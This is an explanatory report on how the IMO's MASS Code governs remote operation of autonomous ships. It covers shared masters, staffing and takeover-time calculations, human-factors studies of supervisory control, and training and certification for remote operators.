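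Two years later, a group of states and maritime organisations wanted to postpone the question. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission to the committee, lists the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom as co-sponsors. It also lists the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), to which seafarers' unions belong, the shipmasters' international federation, and the Nautical Institute, a professional body.

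According to the draft, IMO had not yet discussed in detail when one master could safely command several ships. Its sponsors considered that discussion critical to defining the master's routine and emergency duties. They proposed that the voluntary Code keep the existing manning principles and that research on shared masters wait for the experience-building phase. This would leave room for ships to share a master later. The unions and their co-sponsors wanted evidence first and, until it exists, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

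Timing probably played a part. The committee was then aiming to adopt the voluntary Code in June 2025, at the session for which Germany prepared the draft, according to IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies. A long argument about shared masters could have delayed adoption, and the sponsors wrote that postponing the question would give priority to finishing the Code. Adoption was still delayed to May 2026.

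The adopted Code neither permits nor prohibits sharing a master among several ships. A company that wants to do so can point out that the Code limits how many masters a ship can have but not how many ships a master can have. Other provisions imply that people ashore will deal with several ships. For example, a desk that receives alerts from more than one ship should sort them by ship and be able to pass selected ships' alerts to another desk.

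Opponents of having one master command several ships can point to the provision on emergency alarms, under which "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. If the example ship is on fire and its master commands four others, the master will be busy with the fire while still in command of the other four. Opponents can also cite the Code's standard of safety, since a conventional ship has its own master.

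The opponents of sharing a master have the better argument on emergencies, because a master responsible for five ships cannot be dedicated to one. Sharing could be acceptable in quiet conditions if a second master, already familiar with the other ships, were ready to take them over. In practice the dispute concerns only ships with nobody aboard, since a master who must be aboard one ship cannot also be aboard another. A centre can still assist several ships whose masters are aboard.

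Sharing remote operators between ships is less contentious, but the Code doesn't limit the number of ships each one supervises either. A curriculum proposal hosted by EMSA divides the work by profession. A navigator would monitor the navigation of a whole fleet and intervene when something deviates from the plan, while an engineer would monitor the same fleet's machinery. Each ship would then share several specialists with the rest of the fleet.

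### A staffing calculation

How many ships one operator can supervise depends on how often two of them need a person at once. Suppose each ship needs attention 10% of the time, meaning that someone has to make a decision or take over a task, and that the ships' needs are independent of each other. The 10% is an assumption chosen for illustration. If n is the number of ships and p the share of time that each needs attention, the chance that at least two need it at the same moment is

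P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that no ship needs attention, and np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that exactly one does. With five ships, these are 59% and 33%, which leaves about an 8% chance that two or more need attention at once. With ten ships, that chance rises to about 26%. A lone operator would therefore be overloaded for nearly two hours a day with five ships and more than six hours with ten.

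The chance of an overlap is just as sensitive to how much help each ship needs. If five ships each needed attention 20% of the time, the chance would also be about 26%. A busy stretch of coast, where each ship needs more help, can raise the chance as much as doubling the fleet.

How much a second operator helps depends on how the two divide the work. If each supervises five ships, at least one operator has two or more ships needing attention at once about 16% of the time. If they share all ten and whoever is free takes the next problem, they have too many to handle only 7% of the time, when three or more ships need attention at once. But both operators then have to know all ten ships and keep track of what each is doing. The calculation assumes that operators can switch between ships instantly and that a heavy workload doesn't affect how well they take over.

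### When ships need help together

Ships supervised from one centre often sail the same waters and run the same software, so their problems are not independent. Suppose storms cover the whole coast 5% of the time, and each of five ships needs attention 80% of the time during a storm. In better weather each needs attention about 6% of the time, so the overall average is still 10%.

| Ships needing attention at once | Independent needs | With shared storms |
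|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Four or more | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| All five | 0.001% | 1.6% |

The chance of at least two ships needing help hardly changes, but the time when four or more need it rises from about four hours a year to more than thirteen days. A company that measured only its average workload, or even how often two calls overlapped, would miss this increase. Ramidi argues that companies should staff for the worst demand they can credibly expect, because a ratio of ships to supervisors that works in normal operation may fail when weather, traffic and faults affect several ships together.

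If the forecast shows wind above the example ship's limit of 15 metres per second, the company can bring in more operators or keep some ships in port. When there is no warning, staff on call at home are of little use, because they might need half an hour to reach the centre, and a ship at 12 knots travels six nautical miles in that time. Someone resting in the next room could be at a desk in two minutes, in which time the ship would travel about 740 metres.

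During a network outage, extra staff at the same centre cannot reach the ships either. All five ships enter their fallback states at about the same time, and they may converge if the designers gave them the same waiting area. When the link returns, the operators receive alerts from all five ships together. A second centre on a separate network would help more than adding staff at the first, provided that the ships' certificate records list it and its staff already know the ships.

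A faulty software update may be the hardest case. If the company installs it on every ship at once, the ships could all start missing small boats without raising an alarm, and the operators would not know they needed more people. Updating one ship first and observing it for a while would at least keep the fault from affecting the whole fleet.

Under the Code, designers should consider events that affect several systems of one ship at once, but there is no matching provision for events that affect several ships at once. The Code does class abnormal conditions concerning more than one ship as alarms, which alerts an operator but doesn't ensure that anyone is available to deal with them.

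The rules on handing over command add to the problem when ships share a master. Suppose one master commands all five ships when the storm arrives, and the company wants a colleague to take two of them. The colleague must first establish situational awareness and be fully familiar with both ships, which takes time when little is available. A relief master who has followed those two ships since the start of the shift could take command much sooner, but paying for one would use up part of the money that sharing was supposed to save.

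### Ratios in practice

Figures from working centres are hard to compare with this calculation. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at Ocean Infinity, describes the company's coastal surveillance operation in the Middle East, where a small team ashore oversees several uncrewed vessels. He says the arrangement works only if the data, procedures and decision-making are designed for it, but he gives neither the number of vessels nor the size of the team. Surveillance craft are also a poor guide to how much attention a 120-metre container ship needs.

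The Japanese centre at Nishinomiya supported Genbu and a ferry at the same time, but crews on both ships remained involved, so the demonstration did not test whether one person ashore could handle two uncrewed ships in difficulty.

Øie and colleagues assumed that one operator would supervise three ships. In the calculation above, the ships' needs for attention would overlap only about 3% of the time if they were independent. But the ships all sailed the same route, where one patch of fog could affect them all. Øie and colleagues used the ratio as a starting point for finding hazards, and it does not establish that one operator can safely supervise three ships.

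Companies can collect better evidence during the experience-building phase. Ramidi suggests they record near misses, how often people intervene, communications outages and false alarms. For these records to help set how many ships one person supervises, they need a common clock across all the ships, so that analysts can count how many ships needed a person at the same moment and how many people were free to respond.

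## How long a supervisor needs to take over

An available operator can help a ship only while there is still time to act. Under paragraph 8.7.2 of IMO's MASS Code, crew members and remote operators who manage autonomous functions should always be able and prepared to take them over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Paragraph 8.7.4 adds that they should have "ample time" and enough information to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. The Code gives no figure for ample time.

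A single figure for takeover time would suit few ships, because a small ferry can stop or turn in a fraction of the distance a loaded ore carrier needs. Without one, however, each company has to propose its own figure and each flag administration has to judge it. Chapter 10 comes closest to providing a criterion, which is that software should let people take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations", but that wording would not help an administration decide whether three minutes is enough.

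Taking over safely also takes longer than taking control. An operator can override the software in a second by moving a joystick, but if they do so before understanding the traffic, they may turn towards another ship. Gunhild Sætren, a professor who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, argues in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that an emergency button is only a symbol unless the person has the authority, awareness and time to use it. Ample time therefore has to cover everything from the alert until the ship is out of danger.

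### A time budget

Suppose the example ship is making 12 knots and meets another ship head-on at 15 knots. The tracker can no longer follow the other ship reliably, so the system alerts the remote operator. If d is the distance between the ships in nautical miles and v₁ and v₂ are their speeds in knots, the time until they meet is

t = 3600 d / (v₁ + v₂) seconds

The ships close at 27 knots, or 0.45 miles a minute. An alert at 3 miles leaves 6 minutes 40 seconds, and an alert at 2 miles leaves 4 minutes 27 seconds. The times below are assumptions about how long the necessary steps in that interval take.

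| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| The alert travels from ship to shore | 10 seconds |
| The operator notices it | 20 seconds |
| The operator works out what is happening | 120 seconds |
| The operator decides what to do | 30 seconds |
| The ship turns and moves aside | 120 seconds |
| Total | 300 seconds |

With these figures, the alert at 3 miles leaves 100 seconds to spare, while the alert at 2 miles comes 33 seconds too late. An alert at 2.25 miles would leave just enough time, and every extra mile of warning adds 133 seconds.

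The allowance for turning is tight. If the ship takes 40 seconds to turn 30 degrees and then holds its new heading, it moves about 300 metres sideways in 120 seconds. That avoids a collision, but few masters would plan to pass so close in open water. To pass half a mile away, the ship would need about 200 more seconds, so even the alert at 3 miles would come 100 seconds late. The other ship should also turn to starboard, which would roughly double the gap, but its watch officer may also react late.

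### Why supervision slows people down

A watch officer who has followed an approaching ship for ten minutes already knows where it came from and whether it has changed course. A supervisor who was looking at another screen has to find this out after the alert. Human-factors researchers call this supervisor "out of the loop".

Even crews who navigate by hand often lose track of their surroundings. Müller-Plath's *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* cites earlier research that linked 71% of the human errors in accident reports, and half of all accidents, to problems with situational awareness. Most often, people had failed to perceive something.

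Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automation can make taking over harder. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. The operator's remaining jobs are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.

People who control a process by hand base their decisions on a running picture of its state. Someone who takes over suddenly has to build that picture first. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A remote operator who receives an alert at 2 miles has less than five minutes. Bainbridge also warned that unused manual skills decay, so the operator may handle the ship less well after taking control.

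Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of attention to argue that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm is the obvious remedy, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Øie and colleagues warn that an important alarm can get lost among many lesser ones if alarms are poorly prioritised, and that operators who hear too many alarms become less vigilant.

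Trust adds to the problem. Suppose the example ship's software changes course 20 times a day and gets one change in 10,000 wrong. An operator who checked every change would find an error about once in 500 days. With other ships to watch, most people would start checking less. They may not have time to check anyway, because designers often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more data, and do it faster, than a person can. Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisor can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

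People can also trust a system too little. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance aid. The aid's advice was right 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. They accepted 89% of its recommended turns to starboard but only 63% of its turns to port, which went against the collision rules they had learned. When they followed the advice, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance. An operator on shore could make the same mistake by overriding an unusual but safe manoeuvre.

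### What the ship experiments measured

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) runs a Shore Control Lab, a mock remote operations centre for experiments. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels, which were autonomous ferries according to Veitch's dataset (2023). Some were expert navigators and others were video-game players. Each participant first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them. They then faced an event they had to detect themselves.

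| Factor | Settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom changed, but performance changed little |
| Vessels supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

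The experiment had five factors with two settings each, which make 32 combinations, so there was on average one participant per combination. If the groups were balanced, each comparison in the table was between two groups of 16. That is enough to detect a large effect but gives weak evidence on how the factors combine. Christensen and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a lack of decision support made the shortage of time worse, which is plausible but based on even smaller groups.

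A simulator with clear events and a deadline of a minute or less rewards quick reactions and gives navigators little chance to use their knowledge of weather, fishing gear or other crews' habits. The similar performance of gamers and navigators therefore doesn't mean that a company could staff its centre with gamers. Both deadlines are also much shorter than the 300 seconds in the example ship's budget, so the experiment is better evidence that time pressure harms performance than of how much time a cargo ship's supervisor needs.

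*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a smaller trial in which six participants supervised simulated cargo ships from a prototype shore station built on a standard bridge system. The results suggest that people can reach the limits of human perception even when every technical component is reliable. Bridge displays moved ashore don't convey everything an officer aboard perceives. Øie and colleagues list a reduced sense of the ship's speed, heading and stability among the hazards of remote supervision.

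Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggesting that a takeover would take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. That figure is a useful lower bound for someone already at the controls.

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) reported much longer times in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a survey of 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge of a conventional ship by a junior officer. They reasoned that, from the master's point of view, the ship has been running by itself until the call. The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

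The averages hide wide differences. Nine of the 47 put their emergency time at five minutes, in which the example ship would travel a mile, and the longest answer was ten. The survey also asked about particular incidents:

| Incident | Time to respond and understand | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

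In the most stressful cases, masters had on average about five minutes left to decide and manoeuvre. The most common reason they gave for being called in these cases was collision avoidance, although most of them must have handled many such encounters. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the watch officers called them too late. A remote operator could face the same problem if the software spends too long trying to resolve an encounter before raising an alert.

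The reported times are recollections, and people under stress judge time badly. The sample is also small, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk does not have to make. But the survey fits the unattended bridge that Polaris and Avikus are studying, to which the crew would return when called. The flag administration would have to decide whether a person asleep in a cabin counts as "always prepared" under the Code, and it would have to take the walk into account.

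There is more data on takeover times for cars, but cars are a poor comparison for ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing something else. A driver can see the road directly, and the car responds to the wheel almost at once. A remote operator has to work out from several screens how two ships will move over the next few minutes, and a supplier who quoted the car figures for a ship would leave out most of that work.

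A second person can also help an operator react faster. In the bridge-simulator experiment in *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, chief officers sailed a scenario in the Dover Strait with and without a lookout beside them, and they reacted significantly faster and performed better with the lookout. The scenario involved ordinary navigation, so applying the result to a remote centre is an inference, but a lookout there could plausibly help in the same way by pointing out a vessel while the operator is busy.

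### Showing the system's reasoning

Chapters 9 and 10 of the Code call for systems whose decisions are transparent and explainable. A display could show only the planned course, or it could also show which vessels the software has detected, which one it has classified as a danger and which collision-avoidance rule it is applying. More detail could help a supervisor understand the situation, but it takes longer to read.

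van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, tested this trade-off with 34 navigators. The navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts and types of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

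Navigators who saw more of this information had better situational awareness, and their mental workload did not rise. In complex traffic, the added information offset the loss of comprehension that complexity otherwise caused. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display also gave the reasons for them. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise using such displays with care when time is short.

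The navigators did not have to take control, so the experiment measured how well they understood the system, not how well they would have taken over. The display's design had a firmer basis than in most such tests. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they use to avoid collisions, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators.

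Findings from other industries are mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review from the same research programme, describes one experiment in which people spent longer looking at displays that showed more information, and another in which workload rose, apparently because there was more text to read. In other experiments, workload fell or did not change.

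The extra reading time matters less if the operator reads before the alert. A supervisor who sees during a quiet hour that the software is tracking only five of the boats on the radar can use that knowledge if an alert comes. After the alert, the supervisor needs only the few facts that bear on the next manoeuvre. A sensible display would therefore show the software's reasoning during normal supervision and show less of it when time runs short, with the details available on request. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not test such a display, so a company that wants one should measure whether the change of layout confuses people.

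A company can also explain the system's reasoning before the watch begins. In the first of their two new experiments, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 psychology students beforehand that the aid considered passing distance, deviation from the planned course and the collision rules. The students worked through 40 encounters and had eight seconds after each recommendation to choose a turn. They followed the advice more often and steered more safely than the students in the earlier experiment.

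However, besides adding an explanation, the new aid took the collision rules into account, which the earlier one had not, so its advice may have looked more reasonable to people who had just learned the rules. In the second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. Psychology students working on their own computers differ greatly from watch officers, but the result is a reason to test a confidence display before fitting one to a ship.

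Wróbel and colleagues' survey suggests that a situation is hard to understand from current alarms. Of 37 masters asked about their most stressful calls, 27 rated the watch officer's handover as effective and one rated it ineffective. Eighteen rated the messages and alarms from bridge equipment as effective and 11 rated them ineffective. An officer can tell the master that a trawler has just started to turn and seems not to have seen the ship. With nobody aboard, the remote operator has to work this out from the displays.

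### From the simulator to a real watch

Takeover times measured in simulators are more likely to be too short than too long. Participants arrive rested, know that something is going to happen, and watch for minutes or perhaps half an hour before they face an emergency. A remote operator may complete dozens of watches without one. Veitch and colleagues found that 30 minutes of watching had a minor effect on performance, but Bainbridge expected attention to fail at about that point, so the result is weak evidence of how an operator would perform in the fourth hour of a night watch.

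Experiments may also overestimate how long a supervisor needs. Participants often use an unfamiliar interface on an unfamiliar ship, while a real operator may have supervised the same route for a year and know where the ferries cross and which alarms usually mean a dirty sensor. This knowledge could help them understand a familiar problem faster. It is less likely to help with a problem nobody has seen before, and it could mislead an operator who mistakes that problem for a familiar one.

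As in the main findings, operators at sea probably do worse with less time, more ships and no decision support. How many seconds they need to take over is much less certain because it depends on the ship, the display and the kind of event. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions.

A company can collect better figures for its own ship. Under the Code, remote operators should help validate the system in real scenarios before it is certified, and investigators should be able to reconstruct both the remote operation and the software's decisions from the logs. With synchronised clocks, those logs could show when the ship raised an alert, when the operator acknowledged it and when the ship began to turn. They would not show when the operator understood the situation, but a supervisor or researcher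 could estimate that by pausing a simulator at different moments and asking what the operator knows.

### The budget with measured times

No study measured every step. The table below keeps the 10 seconds for transmission and 120 seconds for turning but replaces the steps between them. It treats the inland-vessel figure as covering everything up to the operator's first action, and adds 30 seconds for the masters to decide.

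| Who takes over | Noticing, understanding and deciding | Total | Alert needed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls, simplified scenario | At least 20 seconds | 150 seconds | 1.1 miles |
| Remote operator, original assumptions | 170 seconds | 300 seconds | 2.3 miles |
| Master called in an emergency, average | 204 seconds | 334 seconds | 2.5 miles |
| Master who needs five minutes | 330 seconds | 460 seconds | 3.5 miles |
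| Slowest master in the survey | 630 seconds | 760 seconds | 5.7 miles |

The alert at 2 miles is early enough only in the simplified scenario. The alert at 3 miles gives the average master enough time but comes a minute too late for one who needs five minutes. An alert timed for the average takeover would come too late in many emergencies, so a company should base its figure for ample time on slow takeovers. For example, if one takeover in twenty takes the remote operator twice the assumed 170 seconds, the alert has to come at about 3.5 miles to cover it.

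The 120 seconds for understanding remains an assumption. The inland experiments were too simple to replace it with a measured value, and the survey combined understanding with the walk to the bridge. Understanding is also the step that training and design could both affect most.

| Step | What training can do | What design and staffing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Nothing | Faster links and direct routing of alerts |
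| Noticing | A little, through good watch habits | Fewer and better-ranked alarms, a second person |
| Understanding | Teach the ship, the route and the software's limits | Show the relevant facts clearly |
| Deciding | Practise choices under time pressure | Offer suitable manoeuvres |
| Turning | Teach operators to turn early and far enough | Better steering or a lower speed |

If training halved the time for understanding and deciding, from 150 seconds to 75, the alert at 2 miles would leave 42 seconds to spare. None of these studies shows that training saves that much time. In the survey, the masters' reported times had almost no correlation with their experience (−0.007), although self-reported times that include a walk are a weak test. An alert one mile earlier would add 133 seconds, whatever the operator's training.

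Alerting the operator earlier, when other ships are farther away, can produce too many alerts. A circle with a radius of 6 miles has four times the area of one with a radius of 3, so in evenly spread traffic it contains four times as many ships. Most of them would pass safely without help, and alerting the operator to each one would create the alarm fatigue that Øie and colleagues warn about. They recommend setting criteria in advance for when the system needs a person's help, and supervising more actively on the parts of a voyage where it is likely to need it. There, the operator would already be following the traffic when the alert came.

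The ship can also gain time by slowing down as soon as it raises the alert, but how much depends on the hazard. Suppose it slows steadily from 12 knots to 6 over five minutes. In the head-on encounter, an alert at 2 miles would then leave 300 seconds instead of 267. That equals the assumed total, but the slower ship would move aside only about 60% as far during its turn. If the hazard were a stationary fishing fleet 2 miles ahead, the same reduction in speed would extend the time from 10 minutes to 17.5.

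All these figures assume that the system raises an alert. If it misses the danger, the 20 seconds for noticing must be replaced by the time until the operator next checks the ship. An operator who checks each ship's cameras and radar every five minutes could notice a new danger up to five minutes late. That would raise the total to as much as 580 seconds, and the operator would need to be able to see the approaching ship from more than 4 miles away.

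An unlit boat may not appear on camera until it is half a mile ahead. At 12 knots that leaves 150 seconds, which is too little under the original assumptions even if the operator is already watching the screen. At 6 knots it would leave 300 seconds, with no margin for the slower turn. A ship relying on cameras alone would therefore have to go slower than 6 knots.

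## The qualifications required of crews and remote operators

Remote operators must be competent to use the extra time that an earlier alert gives them. Masters and officers on conventional ships show their competence with government certificates issued under STCW, the convention on seafarers' training. Remote operators do much of the same work from a desk, but STCW covers only seafarers serving on board seagoing ships. The MASS Code adds a minimum level of qualification for people ashore, although governments apply the Code voluntarily.

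### Certificates under STCW

STCW sorts shipboard work into three levels of responsibility. Ratings who assist with a watch work at the support level, watch officers at the operational level, and masters, chief mates and senior engineers at the management level. For each post, tables in the convention's technical code list what the person must be able to do and how an examiner should judge it.

To earn a certificate, a future watch officer normally spends at least 12 months at sea in an approved training programme, six of them keeping bridge watches under supervision. The example ship would probably be over 3,000 gross tonnage, and commanding a ship of that size takes another 36 months as an officer. This falls to 24 months if at least 12 are as chief mate, so the shortest route to command includes three years of sea service. Officers renew their certificates every five years, usually by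 showing that they spent at least 12 months of that time at sea.

A certificate shows that an officer can navigate ships of a certain size, but the officer still has to learn each new ship. STCW makes the company responsible for familiarising new crew members with the ship's equipment, procedures and characteristics.

### What the MASS Code adds

Under paragraph 14.4.1 of IMO's MASS Code, crew aboard need their ordinary STCW certificates and extra training in the ship's autonomous and remotely operated systems. There should also be evidence that they can operate the ship as their duties require. The training depends on the task allocation summary. On the example ship, an officer who takes the ship out of harbour has to know how to switch on autonomous steering, check that it is following the right route and switch it off. A deckhand who only handles mooring lines needs much less training.

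Under paragraph 14.4.2, remote operators at every level of responsibility should have qualifications no lower than STCW requires. They should also complete additional training in remote operation and in how the centre's and the ship's systems work, and demonstrate that they can perform their functions.

| Person | Basic qualification | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Officer aboard for the harbour passage | Watch officer's certificate | The navigation software, changing modes, drills with the shore centre |
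| Remote operator on a navigational watch | At least a watch officer's level | Remote operation, the centre's and the ship's systems, drills |
| Master ashore | At least the level of a master for a ship of this size | The same, and directing an emergency from shore |
| Remote engineer | At least an engineer officer's level | Monitoring and controlling machinery remotely, drills |

The Code sets no syllabus, minimum hours or pass mark for the additional training. One company could teach remote operation in three days and another in three months, and both could claim to follow the Code unless the flag administration set its own standard. The Code refers to "appropriate training and certification requirements" for remote operators who keep watches, but it does not create a certificate for them. Germany's draft of March 2025 required remote operators to be "trained, certified and familiarised"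 when assigned to a ship, while the adopted provision mentions only familiarisation at that stage.

Familiarisation covers both the ship and the centre, including equipment, procedures and documents. An operator new to the example ship might need to learn which directions the cameras cover poorly, how long the rudder takes to respond to a command from shore, and where the ship will go if the link fails. Someone who supervises five ships needs to learn all five. This is easier with sister ships, but they may run different versions of the software.

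The Code also says that where a ship uses a remote operations centre, crew and remote operators should practise emergencies and system failures together, and any drills required of the ship should include the centre. Suppose fire breaks out in the engine room while the harbour crew is aboard. If the officer and the remote engineer each expect the other to stop the ventilation fans, the fans will keep feeding the fire. Chapter 14 does not specify how often to hold joint drills. This could be a problem for the example ship, because different harbour crews may board it at each port and the remote operators may never have practised with some of them.

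Crew and remote operators also need to understand each other. The Code extends the SOLAS rules on working language to the centre, which matters if a Norwegian centre supervises a ship with a Filipino harbour crew, for example. Those rules require the ship to have an established working language and make English the default for safety messages between ships or with the shore.

The chapter on maintenance calls for qualified people, aboard or ashore, who can diagnose and correct system faults. STCW has a certificate for electro-technical officers, who maintain a ship's electrical and electronic systems, but none for maintaining navigation software based on machine learning. The company will probably depend on the supplier's engineers, whose competence neither STCW nor chapter 14 covers.

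### How firm the minimum is

Paragraph 14.1.2 of the Code seems to weaken the minimum for remote operators. Under it, administrations "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles at a remote operations centre, while paragraphs 14.2.2 and 14.4.2 call for qualifications no lower than STCW requires. A company looking for cheaper staff could argue that paragraph 14.1.2 makes the minimum optional.

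A more convincing reading is that the paragraphs serve different purposes. Paragraph 14.1.2 gives administrations a basis for using STCW standards ashore, since STCW itself covers people aboard. Paragraph 14.1.3 lets them treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, so that the watchkeeping rules can apply there. Paragraph 14.4.2 sets the level required. On this reading, an administration could accept another route to that level, such as naval training, but not a lower level.

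The word "may" is deliberate. IMO records that the working group that finalised the Code in May 2026 reconsidered paragraph 14.1.2 and reaffirmed it. Germany's draft gave administrations less discretion. It required remote operators on watch to be qualified "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship", which would seem to include sea service. The adopted phrase, "a level not less than", lets an administration argue that someone reached that level without sea service.

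The difference has limited legal effect for now because all these paragraphs belong to a voluntary code. If the mandatory version keeps both phrases, whom a company may employ could depend on how administrations interpret them.

### The STCW review

IMO's ongoing revision of STCW would be the obvious place to set binding rules for remote operators. The Maritime Safety Committee ordered a comprehensive review in April 2022 (IMO, *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*). The first phase, which ended in February 2025, looked for gaps in 22 areas, including emerging technologies on ships (IMO, *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)*, 2025). The second phase is to draft amendments.

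Delegates reviewing the STCW Convention, which sets training standards for seafarers, identified more than 400 gaps. One entry in IMO's *Comprehensive Review of the 1978 STCW Convention and Code* (2025) notes that the convention may need new definitions "to address emerging technology and trends". Drafting began in 2026 with the chapters on deck and engine officers. The new subjects scheduled for those chapters were harassment, mental health, ballast water and cybersecurity, but not remote operation or the supervision of AI navigation systems.

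DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* reports that in February 2025 the sub-committee noted that detailed training requirements for autonomous ships had to wait until the MASS Code's technical requirements were final. This order makes sense, because nobody can write a good syllabus for a job that the rules have not yet defined. The technical requirements became final in May 2026, and the Maritime Safety Committee then assigned the sub-committee to help revise the Code, but the working group ran out of time to write specific requests, so the committee left them for its December session.

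IMO can produce training guidance sooner when it chooses to. At the same May session, the committee approved interim training guidelines for crews of ships that burn ammonia or methanol, although the Cook Islands pointed out that operational experience with ammonia was still limited. The committee approved nothing comparable for remote operators. Interim guidelines could set a common syllabus before the convention is amended, and IMO could revise them as centres gained experience.

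Where a ship has officers aboard, existing STCW rules require them to hold the usual certificates, however much of the navigation the software does. The sub-committee also agreed that regulation I/13, on trials, applies to trials of autonomous ships. That regulation lets governments test other ways of performing shipboard duties, including with automated systems, for a limited time if they are at least as safe as the normal arrangements. For remote operators in regular service, the binding requirements are those in the flag state's law and in the conditions it attaches to the ship's approval. A company with ships under several flags may therefore need one group of operators to meet several sets of rules.

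### Courses for remote operators

Britain has official guidance on training remote operators, MGN 703, and the government has assessed a course against it. SeaBot Maritime, a training company, teaches the course at the University of Plymouth's Marine Station. It uses theory, practical exercises and simulated scenarios to teach remote control of vessels, situational awareness and decision-making in changing conditions. MarineLink's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026) reports that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency first recognised the course voluntarily in 2022 and carried out its new assessment while the course was running. The new recognition applies only to the course in Plymouth.

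The course is meant to build on existing maritime experience. This suits an officer moving ashore, but someone without such experience would need much more training first. The announcement gives no length, entry requirement, pass standard or renewal period. A company would have to ask about all four before relying on the course for the example ship, because the MASS Code calls for evaluated competence, which a record of attendance does not show.

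The British rules also developed from work with much smaller vessels. The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), a voluntary code with a section on operators' training and qualifications, is meant mainly for craft under 24 metres. A survey boat of that size can stop or turn away quickly. An operator trained on one could misjudge how early a 120-metre container ship has to start its turn, and would then need training on a ship of the right size or a simulator of one.

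DNV instead publishes a competence standard for remote control centre operators, along with a recommended practice for certifying them. The standard sets out what operators must be able to do, so different schools can teach to it and examiners can test against it. Recognising a single course is simpler, but an employer learns little from it about operators who trained elsewhere. DNV's standard is private, and each flag administration has to decide whether to accept it as evidence of competence.

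For operators to move between centres and flags, administrations would have to agree on a common minimum that states which topics training covers, what trainees must do under test, and how soon they must do it again. A list of topics would not be enough, because two courses may both cover loss of the satellite link, but one may explain it in a lecture while the other requires each trainee to bring a simulated ship through it.

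### What happened with electronic charts

Shipping went through a similar change with ECDIS, the electronic chart display and information system. An ECDIS shows the ship's position continuously on a digital chart and can warn of shallow water ahead. SOLAS made the system compulsory for most large ships in stages between 2012 and 2018. The 2010 amendments to STCW added competence with ECDIS to deck officers' training, and officers who lack it may serve only on ships without the system.

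The training begins with a generic course on principles that apply to every system. IMO's model course takes 40 hours. The company then familiarises officers with the equipment on their own ship, because menus, symbols and alarm settings differ between makers. An officer who can set the depth alarm on one system may be unable to find it on another.

Before training on electronic chart systems (ECDIS) became compulsory, some ships relied on them even though their officers had never learned to use them. The cargo ship CFL Performer ran aground on a sandbank off the English coast in 2008. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found that the ship navigated mainly by ECDIS and that none of its bridge officers had been trained to use it.

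Completing the required training does not always make officers competent with a navigation system. In 2013 the tanker Ovit grounded on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait after a junior officer planned a route straight across it and the master did not check the plan properly. The audible alarm on the ship's electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) was also not working. According to the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the officers had received the required training on the ship's ECDIS but could not use it effectively.

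A later joint study by the MAIB and its Danish counterpart looked at how officers used ECDIS in ordinary service. Officers valued having the ship's position constantly on the chart, but many made little use of the automatic safety functions, and frequent alarms annoyed them. More training in setting alarms would not help much if the alarms keep sounding when nothing is wrong, so part of the solution is better design.

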